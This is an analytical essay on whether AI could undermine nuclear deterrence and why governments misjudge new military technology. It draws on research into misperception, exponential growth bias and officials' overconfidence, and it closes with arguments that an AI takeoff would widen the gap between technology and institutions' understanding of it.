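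Missile submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far, and the boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could respond with jamming and decoys, including loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. The attacker also has to find every boat at the same moment. If ten are at sea and the chance of finding each is 95 percent, the chance of missing at least one is 40 percent. Even at 99 percent, it is about 10 percent. These figures assume that the searches are independent, but a breakthrough that exposed one boat might expose them all, which would improve the attacker's chances.

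Govind Pimpale has made the most detailed reply. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argued that the cost of finding submarines and intercepting missiles has protected them more than physical limits have. If AI did most of the design and engineering, a country with a large lead could afford radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, underwater drones to follow the submarines they find, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space, perhaps by the mid-2030s. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he added that a surprise attack in peacetime would be easier than usually assumed, because Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrison and only a handful of submarines at sea.

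His cost figures support a smaller claim than he makes. At the two launch companies he examined, research, administration and sales made up between 49 and 70 percent of spending. If AI made all of that free and nothing else cheaper, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. He forecasts a tenfold drop because he expects AI to also make components and production-line engineering cheaper. But in his own example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it must stop costs $1 million, so a tenfold drop in the interceptor's price would only make them equal. The $100,000 interceptor he describes would require a hundredfold drop.

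Nobody can test a disarming strike in advance, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard as a severe constraint. An attacker cannot rehearse against every submarine at once, and trying out malware on a rival's command network might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's weapons were. American leaders used a uranium bomb in 1945 without a full test, but they risked losing only the bomb, whereas a failed disarming strike could lead to the loss of several cities. A navy can, however, practise tracking submarines for years without attacking them. Winter-Levy acknowledged that the United States was quite good at this from the 1960s to the 1980s, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Pimpale also suggested that a country could build its system openly and wait for its rival to give in, which needs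 no attack but gives the rival time to respond.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, summarised their view that even if a strike destroyed 95 percent of Russian or Chinese weapons, the remaining 5 percent could still do more harm than any leader would accept. American policy has long been based on a different view, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and Winter-Levy said this is still debated.

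Missile defence matters here because it could intercept the missiles that survive. If five percent of an arsenal of 300 single-warhead missiles survived, there would be fifteen warheads to stop. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit, which allows almost three shots per warhead. If misses are independent, only one or two warheads would get through. If each warhead travels with ten decoys that the defence cannot tell apart from it, there are 165 targets, and about thirteen warheads would get through. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI can recognise decoys. Winter-Levy thought it might help, but rivals would hide or falsify the data it needed for training. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND scholar Edward Geist expects AI to improve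 deception and so make the battlefield harder to read.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least confident that their argument holds in a fast takeoff. If AI improves faster than rivals can adapt, one side's weapons could become temporarily vulnerable. An advance in analyzing intelligence that a country already collects would be almost invisible, so its rival might not know to respond. Their case is the stronger one for the slower developments most officials expect, because netting, decoys and faster trucks are cheap and a defender can use them without equally good AI.

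### Wonder-weapons

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, applied similar doubts to warfare in general. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for the university's Perry World House, he asked what artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would do for the first army to have it. He left open whether AGI was near, and thought its advantages would be real but easy to overstate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this case when they call AI a normal technology.

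Weisiger argued that intelligence has limits against a deliberately unpredictable opponent. If a defender guards one of two mountain passes and chooses by tossing a coin, even the cleverest attacker will pick the unguarded pass only half the time. Germany's plan in 1940 was a gamble for the same reason, and an AGI could have found the best gamble but not made it safe. This argument holds when the odds are fixed, but technology can change them. For example, an attacker with enough cheap drones could send them through both passes.

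Weisiger also doubted that speed would be decisive. In Ukraine each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and netting, and an army that relied on AI would lose equipment quickly. But Russia and Ukraine have fought with broadly similar technology. Biddle found that the technological gaps in past land wars were small, which suggests that few historical cases can show what a much larger gap would do. A takeoff that reached factories would also make lost equipment easier to replace. Weisiger himself expected AI to widen the gap between the armies that used it well and the rest.

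People have long feared a cyberattack that would disable a whole society, but none has happened, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to try. A further argument for doubting the threat is that an AGI would have no reliable way into a computer that is physically cut off from other networks. Malware has reached such computers at least once. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. That attack took long preparation and fell far short of disarming a country.

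His last point was that military victory did not let the United States impose the government it wanted on Afghanistan or Iraq. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI would let one country run the world, but a weaker one if the aim is only to disarm a rival, since the winner would not have to govern the rival's country afterwards.

Weisiger concluded that military AI would destabilise politics only if leaders believed inflated claims about its immediate effects. Pimpale thinks the claims may be true, but agreed that belief in them would matter before anyone had built the weapons. Governments that expected to lose their deterrent would enlarge their arsenals, prepare to launch on warning and perhaps attack a rival's chip supply, and some might consider preventive war. In a 2025 LawAI commentary, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib also expected countries to take high risks to preserve their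 ability to threaten a nuclear strike if AGI put that ability in doubt. Wrongly announcing the end of deterrence could therefore help cause some of these dangers.

### Which mistake is more common

Lists of bad predictions make it look as though leaders nearly always underestimate new technology, because the lists start with technologies that succeeded. A general who dismissed aeroplanes in 1911 is easy to include because everybody knows what aeroplanes became, whereas readers would need an explanation of a failed weapon to understand why a general was wrong to have great hopes for it. Few people quote those who believed in nuclear-powered aircraft, for example. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviets were flying a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, and the United States gave up its own nuclear aircraft in 1961 after spending about a billion dollars.

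Selective memory can greatly distort how common each kind of mistake appears. Suppose leaders dismissed twenty real threats and raised twenty false alarms, and later writers remembered half of the dismissals but only one in ten of the false alarms. Readers would find ten dismissals and two false alarms, and conclude that dismissal was five times as common.

Government files may be biased the other way. Officials who plan for air raids or missile attacks have to consider the worst case, and historians can later mistake it for what those officials expected. Precautions also make forecasts harder to check, because nobody knows how many people would have died in London without shelters. The same people often err in both directions. British planners overestimated how many people bombing would kill and underestimated how many it would leave homeless. American intelligence analysts predicted the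 Soviet bomb too late and Soviet missiles too early, possibly because they did not want to be surprised again.

A proper count would take everything experts and officials predicted at some date, before anyone knew which technologies would matter, and score all of it. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) did part of this by having experts grade forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Overall accuracy was quite high, though it differed sharply between information technology and technology meant to have physical effects. But the forecasters were specialists writing in peacetime, not ministers deciding whether to fight, and most of the forecasts were about what would exist rather than who could then defeat whom. The grading also left out any weapon that no forecaster had thought of.

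## Why people and institutions misjudge new technology

British planners expected far more deaths from bombing than occurred, while American analysts expected the Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, and Soviet missiles sooner. Neither resistance to change nor panic alone can explain errors in both directions. Some of the likely causes lie in how individuals think, and psychologists have tested these in experiments, mostly on students. Others lie in how armed services and governments work, where the evidence is a modest number of historical cases. These cases are harder to interpret than the experiments, but they involve real officers and ministers.

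### Fitting new evidence to old beliefs

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that decision-makers tend to fit new information into theories they already hold, and so tend to perceive what they expect. A theory has more influence when the information is ambiguous and when the person is confident in the theory.

He drew partly on an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards for a fraction of a second. Some cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. People needed a longer look to recognise these than ordinary cards, and at first they often mistook them for ordinary cards. People found it very hard to abandon a wrong guess once something had partly confirmed it.

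An officer who thinks aeroplanes are toys could read reports from an exercise and take an engine failure as typical, but attribute a successful flight to good weather.

Jervis did not think it was necessarily irrational to keep a view despite contrary evidence. No theory fits every observation, and someone who changed his mind at each odd report would never hold a view for long. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved. He crossed out his first observation, put a question mark beside the second, and so missed discovering Neptune. But measurement errors are far more common than new planets, and Jervis warned against condemning people like Lalande too quickly. He still thought that scholars and decision-makers hold on to a view too long more often than they give it up too soon.

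People who turn out to be right may be no more open-minded than those who turn out to be wrong. Jervis argued that Churchill, like Chamberlain, fitted each German move in the 1930s into his existing beliefs, but Churchill's beliefs were better. So it is hard for a government to find good judges of a new weapon by looking for people who seem flexible.

Jervis was writing about how leaders judge other states' intentions. Weapons are easier to judge in one respect, because officers can test them. But nobody can test a weapon's effect on the balance of power before a war. If existing beliefs matter most where evidence is ambiguous, they should distort judgements of that effect more than judgements of what the weapon can do. The machine gun fits this pattern, since European generals agreed on how fast it fired but disagreed about what the siege of Port Arthur implied for the next war. Jervis also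 cautioned that states are not individuals, and that psychological findings should be applied to organisations only with great care.

### Reasoning by analogy

People usually start thinking about an unfamiliar thing by comparing it with something they know. Admiral Leahy compared the atomic bomb with chemical explosives, and Lord Cherwell compared the German rocket with British ones. Both knew the familiar weapon well, which probably made them more confident in the comparison.

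Superficial similarities can be enough to suggest an analogy. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich described an imaginary international crisis to students and asked what the United States should do. One version included details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, while another recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats. The details had no bearing on the decision, but students who read the Second World War version were more willing to intervene.

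In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the records of American deliberations over Vietnam in 1965. He argued that officials used comparisons with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu to work out what was at stake and which options would succeed, rather than just adding them to speeches afterwards. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders rely especially on events they lived through, above all their country's last major war. According to a review of the book on The Cove, an Australian Army website, people do not usually examine their basic beliefs until a shock or an unpleasant choice forces them to.

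These studies concern decisions to fight, but they apply fairly well to technology because a new weapon has no track record, so people judge it by analogy. Analogies can also be useful. The CIA's analysts got the pace of the Soviet bomb project nearly right by using the American project as a timetable.

Different analogies for AI imply very different policies. Someone who compares it to nuclear weapons will look for a small number of states and a material to control, while someone who compares it to electricity will expect firms to adopt it gradually over decades. In ChinaTalk's July 2025 interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, secretary of the navy under President Clinton, compared AI to the coming of the market economy. He said that people in 1500 could not have guessed what the market economy would do over two centuries to families, cities, public health and the state. He expected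 AI to bring changes on that scale, perhaps in less than a decade, and concluded that nobody could predict them with much confidence.

### Exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor in each period. Suppose some measure of a technology starts at 1 and doubles every four months. It rises by 1 in the first four months, and a person who extrapolates linearly expects it to rise by 1 every four months after that.

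| Months | True value | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 20 | 32 | 6 |
| 24 | 64 | 7 |

After two years the true value is 2⁶, or 64, and the guess is too low by a factor of about nine. The straight line would take 21 years to reach 64. Waiting for more data helps only a little. Someone who drew the line after one year, when the value had risen from 1 to 8, would expect 15 after two.

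In a classic experiment published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked what the index would be five years later, when it would reach about 22,000 if the trend continued. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

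*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), by Wagenaar and H. Timmers, describes how people seemed to reach these answers. They applied a constant growth factor, but it was far too small because they typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who used exactly a fifth would predict a rise of 2^(6/5), or about 2.3-fold, instead of the 64-fold rise in the table. That is even lower than the straight line.

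Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the 1975 experiment seriously flawed and complained that researchers keep citing it. A person could also sensibly give a low answer, because most real growth eventually slows and they might expect pollution to level off.

In a later experiment, reported in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele avoided that difficulty by stating the growth rate. In March 2020 they told Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of a disease and that the number was growing by 26 percent a day. The students had to estimate, without a calculator, how many people would be infected in 30 days. The answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000, and 90 percent of the students guessed too low. Adding 26 percent of the original 974 each day would give about 8,600, so the median guess was much closer to linear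 growth than to the correct answer. The experiment found the same error as the 1975 study, though with a different design, at a time when newspapers were full of warnings about it. Of these students, 83 percent thought that most of the others would guess too low.

Wording made a large difference. Other students were told that cases doubled every three days, which is practically the same rate. Their median guess was 256,000, and 67 percent of them guessed too low. When Schonger and Sele asked how many infections the country would avoid by cutting daily growth from 26 to 9 percent, the students did even worse. The correct answer is about 986,000, and the median guess among those who saw percentages was 8,600. Governments more often face this kind of question, since they can usually speed up or slow down a process but seldom stop it.

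It is uncertain how much exponential growth bias affects national leaders. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of the research, notes that the bias also occurs among people with advanced training in mathematics, and that heads of state played down COVID-19 or failed to respond to it in the early months. But those leaders were also weighing the cost of closing their economies and had unreliable case counts, so a slow response does not prove that they misjudged exponential growth. Ministers also have advisers who can calculate where a trend would lead if it continued, though calculation cannot establish whether it will. The bias probably matters most before advisers are involved, when a minister decides from a quick impression whether a trend deserves a briefing.

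People are also poor at noticing when they need help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) let participants pay for help with the arithmetic, and found that the amount they were willing to pay had little to do with how much it would have helped them.

### Overconfidence among officials

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has tested whether national security officials can judge how much they know. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at four institutions for advanced military education, such as the US National War College, and in most classes over 90 percent took part. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements about military, economic and political affairs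 was true, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The survey produced 63,130 estimates, far more than any earlier public collection from such officials.

In surveys, officials were overconfident when judging whether statements were true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. A group of 775 ordinary people who took one of the same surveys was about as overconfident.

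Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. An official who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Because 57 percent of the statements rated at 90 percent were true, their average score is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.35. Saying 57 percent each time would have averaged about 0.25, which is also the score for answering 50 percent to every question. The officials averaged 0.280 overall, and 68 percent of them scored worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their excessive certainty cancelled out its benefit.

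They also leaned towards believing whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked half of one group for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, the average total was 110 percent, and the total was above 100 percent for 244 of the questions.

This complicates the idea that officials cling to established views. People may overestimate the probability of whatever they are asked about, whether that is a rival having a working superweapon or the old balance of power still holding. So whether they overestimate or underestimate how much has changed could depend partly on who frames the question.

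Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. At the start of the survey, randomly selected officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident, with a graph of the results, and that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read the explanation (lower is better), and 91 percent of the gain came from giving more cautious estimates. The improvement was small, and the trained officials still did worse on average than if they had answered 50 percent to everything. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

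The study tested quick intuitions in surveys, not decisions about technology. Officials take more care over real decisions, and colleagues check their drafts. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence office and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller studied a topic closer to new weapons, nuclear proliferation. The 199 judgments he examined from American intelligence estimates were quite overconfident at first but improved over the years.

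Friedman replies that first impressions influence later analysis, and that leaders often decide without much analysis. He cites the Bush administration, which made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. His argument seems right for a crisis, but a government that spends two years on a weapons programme has many chances to correct a first impression.

### Services and their weapons

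Armed services train and promote people to use particular weapons. A new weapon may threaten an officer's career as well as his service's budget, and the people who know most about a kind of warfare usually have the most to lose if it changes. They also write the reports that ministers rely on. A minister with no stake in cavalry could therefore overrate it because every expert she asked had spent his career in the cavalry.

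Political scientists disagree about how armies stop misjudging new technology. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars, argues that military organisations dislike uncertainty and seldom innovate by themselves. They change mainly after a defeat, or when civilian leaders who fear an enemy intervene. In the late 1930s, for example, British ministers insisted on more fighters, although the Air Staff preferred bombers.

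Stephen Peter Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), doubted that civilians or rebellious officers could do much to make a military innovate in peacetime. He argued that respected senior officers bring about innovation by creating a new route to promotion. Admiral William Moffett did this for American naval aviation, helped by a 1926 law that reserved command of aircraft carriers for officers qualified in aviation. Young pilots could then hope to become admirals, but the navy had to wait for them to rise through the ranks.

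Posen and Rosen drew on a limited number of countries and periods, and some of the same history supports both their theories. Their evidence concerns real militaries, so it applies to the present more directly than a card experiment does. But much of what they explain is institutional lag, which can occur even when leaders judge a technology correctly. For example, an admiral may understand what carriers can do and still promote the battleship officers he has known for thirty years.

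### Secrecy, noise and crowded desks

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known account of how evidence gets lost inside a government. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she called clues to a particular danger "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them "noise". In October 1941, American codebreakers decoded a Japanese diplomatic message that asked the consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor by area. Its meaning seemed obvious after the attack, but at the time Japanese officials were also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and Seattle, and most American analysts expected an attack in south-east Asia.

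Secrecy made the signals harder to use. To protect the codebreaking, officials let only a few people in Washington see the decoded messages, and those people had to hand them back after reading. The commanders in Hawaii did not receive them. Secrecy also meant that Truman knew little about the atomic bomb as vice-president. This practice, which officials call compartmentation, can keep an intelligence report from the only technical expert who would understand it.

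The US Navy also misjudged a technology before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Early in 1941 the Navy Department advised that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water, and the harbor was only about 40 feet deep. In June the department warned that newer torpedoes could run in much shallower water. This was a good warning, but the fleet had already received many others, and it still put up no torpedo nets. The Japanese had fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins to stop them diving into the mud.

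Current crises draw attention away from new technology. In the interview, Danzig described a habit of putting today's readiness above everything else, for example when officials urgently need munitions to send to Ukraine, though he accepted that these needs are real. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had a similar effect. The technology for hunting terrorists and jamming roadside bombs was of limited use for a war against Russia or China.

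Danzig also saw the opposite habit in the same officials, who put off change because they expected something much better to come. Some justified their passivity on AI by saying that artificial general intelligence would transform everything anyway. He compared them to people who had thought nuclear weapons would let their countries do without strong conventional forces. He regards AI's progress as "spiky", fast in some tasks and slow in others, so waiting for artificial general intelligence would waste advances that are already usable. His main example is software, where a country gains a large but temporary advantage if it uses AI to find and repair flaws in its systems before an enemy exploits them.

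Danzig's *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (RAND Corporation, 2025), like the work of Posen and Rosen, mostly describes lag. Danzig wrote that the Defense Department was well aware of AI and did not need a wake-up call, but that it needed to "get out of bed". This is an experienced insider's judgment, offered as a case study, and it is good evidence about how the department behaves but weaker evidence about what its leaders believe.

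Slow procurement is also mainly a form of lag, but it can lead to misperception. The Pentagon chose the maker of the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Over such a long period, a department tends to judge new technology by whether it suits the programme already under way. Its officers also get little practice with newer technology, and practice often changes their minds, as it did with machine guns in the British army.

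### What rivals choose to show

A government sees only part of its rivals' strength, and its rivals have some control over which part. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Brendan Green and Austin Long examined military capabilities that work only while secret, such as a method of tracking submarines. A state that reveals one may frighten its rival into concessions, but it also helps the rival find a countermeasure. If the state keeps quiet, the rival doesn't know the real balance of power and has no reason to make concessions. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy life on earth if anyone attacks the country, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't told anyone about it.

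Earlier scholars mostly thought that states had little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long argued that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes do have a reason. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if the capability is replaceable and the state doubts that its rival can counter it. Their main case was American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War.

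The weapons a government can see may be a biased sample, because a rival may be showing the ones it can do without and hiding those that would stop working if anyone knew about them. It may also show things to mislead. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal part of a capability to make competitors spend money on defences against something they do not fully understand. According to a War on the Rocks article, the United States used disclosure successfully against the Soviet Union, for example when it unveiled two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2.

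Experts can misjudge even a weapon in full view. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, James Holmes (2020) of the US Naval War College recalled the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet and American warships. Soviet ships looked formidable because missiles and antennae crowded their decks, while the better American ships looked harmless because they stored their missiles inside the hull. Holmes thought it was just as hard to tell whether China's modern destroyers match the American ships they resemble.

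Secrecy about a weapon can also mislead the government that owns it. Holmes pointed out that crews who never practise with a hidden weapon under realistic conditions may find that it works badly, or not at all. Their government could then overrate the weapon for years.

These causes affect national leaders directly, so we don't have to generalize from studies of students. But a leader who misses strength that a rival has hidden well misjudges the rival only if he assumes that what he can see is all it has.

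### Bias or caution

A defender of the generals could say that most of this is prudence. Most promising weapons disappoint, or take far longer than their inventors claim, and an army that bought every one of them would have no money left for the weapons that work. Jervis himself held that people can be too ready to change their minds. The defender could add that officers who resist new weapons are usually right, and that people remember only the times they were wrong.

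How much doubt is reasonable depends on how much evidence there is. Suppose one in ten new kinds of weapon works as promised, and that those that work pass a realistic trial 80 percent of the time, while the rest pass 20 percent of the time. After one successful trial, the chance that the weapon works is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent. After two it is 64 percent, and after three it is 88 percent, if the trials are independent. A cautious officer can therefore reasonably doubt that a weapon works after one success, but not remain just as doubtful after three.

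Real trials seldom come with such figures, and Levy (1983) emphasized in *Misperception and the Causes of War* how difficult it is to identify a misperception at all. But a sceptic's behaviour can help distinguish caution from bias. A cautious sceptic can say beforehand what result would change his mind, changes it when that result arrives, and is willing to pay for a cheap trial. The general who wanted to put Applin's book on machine guns away for ten years was proposing to wait without learning anything.

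Another way to test whether people doubt a new weapon out of caution is to see whether they are as cautious about weapons they like. The British Air Staff, whose main weapon was the bomber, relied on an untested figure for bombing casualties for well over a decade. If the same officers had demanded extensive proof before accepting fighters or radar, caution would not explain the difference. It also helps to check the views of people who have the same information but no stake in the result. If the evidence really is weak, they should be about as doubtful as the officers.

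The most convincing evidence would be a long record of one organisation's judgments, including the weapons it rejected that proved useless. Few such records exist. As Friedman noted, national security officials rarely state their uncertainty explicitly, and governments often classify the judgments that matter most.

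## Why an AI takeoff could make misjudgment worse

European generals misjudged the machine gun after nearly thirty years in which to study it. The argument that leaders would do worse in an AI takeoff has four premises:

1. Automated research would bring militarily important technologies sooner.
2. The time that people and institutions need to understand those technologies would shrink much less.
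3. Past experience would offer little guidance.
4. More of the decisive facts would be private information, which a state knows about its own strength or plans and its rivals do not.

If all four are true, beliefs about the balance of power would lag further behind reality than they do now. Most of this argument comes from Cotton-Barratt, who made it in a few paragraphs and did not estimate the size of the effect.

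### What a fixed delay does when technology speeds up

If an army takes three years to turn clear evidence about a technology into new doctrine, its doctrine is three years behind when research moves at its ordinary pace. If research speeds up tenfold and the army still takes three years, its doctrine falls behind by 30 years of research at the ordinary pace, like an army facing the tanks and dive-bombers of 1940 with plans from 1910.

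The gap widens gradually. Suppose an army's doctrine lags technology by three years, and the pace of progress jumps tenfold. A year later, the doctrine still reflects the technology of two years before the jump. Measured at the old pace, it is 12 years behind: two from before the jump and ten from the year since. The gap reaches 21 years after two years and 30 after three. To stay only three years behind by this measure, the army would have to cut its delay to less than four months.

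Forecasting would become harder if an AI takeoff compressed a decade of ordinary technological change into one year. An official in 2026 who asked what a rival might have in 2027 would face roughly the problem of predicting 2036 at the ordinary pace.

Doctrine may be outdated only because institutions are slow to change, but faster progress also makes leaders' beliefs go out of date sooner. If technology advances at ten times the normal pace, a minister whose last good briefing was six months ago has missed what would normally be five years of progress.

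AI already improves fast enough to cause this problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) noted that the best models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing on difficult science questions, and that two years later the best models outscored experts with doctoral training. The questions had no direct military significance, but anyone who judged AI's limits by the 2023 results would have had to revise that judgment by 2025.

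### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse asked readers to imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. In this compressed decade, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real negotiations and later wrote that if those involved had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

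Other cases look just as bad at ten times the speed. Truman would have nine days, instead of 90, between his full briefing on the atomic bomb and his conversation with Stalin at Potsdam. Some six weeks before the first V-2 landed, the British cabinet committee would be arguing about whether such a rocket could exist. The CIA's error about the Soviet bomb would shrink from nearly four years to less than five months, but so would the time in which the government could have used a better estimate.

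MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out that if every process sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. The danger comes from uneven acceleration, so they offered a second version, in which technology advances as far as it did between 1925 and 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A takeoff might feel more like this to a minister, though this version leaves out the AI systems that could keep working while she slept.

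They expected the acceleration because human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and they estimated that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. This growth has little effect on total research effort until AI contributes a large share of it. Suppose AI does one percent as much research as people do, and its contribution grows tenfold each year. After one year AI adds 10 percent to the human effort, after two it adds as much as people do, and after three the total is eleven times what people do alone. Even an observer without exponential growth bias would have seen little reason for alarm in the first year.

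An elevenfold increase in research effort would produce a less than elevenfold increase in technological progress, and the gains would vary by field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected progress to speed up most in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can do much of their work by reasoning or simulation. They expected a smaller speedup in particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. By the same logic, codebreaking, hacking and sensor data analysis should speed up well before submarine development does.

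### The case that adoption will stay slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what happens in laboratories is a poor guide to what happens outside them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades.

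They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, individuals start to use them, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A model that passes the bar exam may still be too unreliable for legal work, because that work differs from answering exam questions. Users need time to learn, and factories got the full benefit of electricity only after their owners reorganised them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

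*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) also disputes the most popular evidence of rapid adoption, that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. Many people will try a free and famous product once, but almost a year after OpenAI added its more capable "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than one percent of users used them on any given day.

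Other evidence is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years, but medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the lack of economy-wide effects is consistent with slow adoption, but also with the early part of a productivity J-curve, when firms gain little while they reorganise and a good deal afterwards.

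Military AI may not follow the same path, in which armies would change at a familiar pace even if research raced ahead, and leaders would have years to watch and learn. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as an exception that needs its own analysis. Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, argues that the usual limits on adoption are weak in the military. A company that adopts a bad AI tool risks lawsuits and its own money, while an armed service passes much of the harm from failure to taxpayers and to civilians in the war zone, and worries more about an enemy that moves first. The Pentagon's AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned AI. Exercises that use too little AI can have their funding reviewed.

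Sullivan's clearest case is Israel, where AI tools raised the number of targets the army identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Outsiders cannot tell how accurate the targeting was.

Most of his examples are software that runs on existing computers and directs existing weapons. New hardware takes longer, as the slow arrival of the F-35 and the Replicator drones showed. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, from the US Army War College, finds that American defence acquisition cannot keep up with how quickly China and Russia adapt. In another interview that Rodriguez summarised, the guest expected AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare because logistics do not hold it back there. The guest also put AI at roughly one percent of the US defence budget. Automated research is therefore most likely to bring new military technology soon in hacking and intelligence, and least likely to do so for anything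 that needs a new factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a takeoff will happen, because they think AI that improves its own design would still face external limits, such as the need to learn from real-world use. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would make such limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself. In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that if AI able to do virtually everything people do arrived and spread in the next decade, things would not be normal.

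So their evidence about hospitals and law firms mostly suggests that a takeoff is less likely. It is weaker evidence that a takeoff, once under way, would be easy to understand. Their point about testing and production would still apply during a takeoff, since a better missile design would still have to be tested and built.

### Davidson on procurement

Slow adoption of new military technology is reassuring only if everyone adopts it slowly. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, made this point in a short post, *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*. If technology advances 30 times faster than before and a military takes three years to buy it, the military's equipment is 90 years out of date at the earlier pace of progress, which Davidson rounded to 100. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on its armed forces, and he suggested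 that someone with technology 30 to 100 years more advanced might defeat them for $10 billion. He had in mind a private company, or a clique inside the government that ignored the normal procurement rules.

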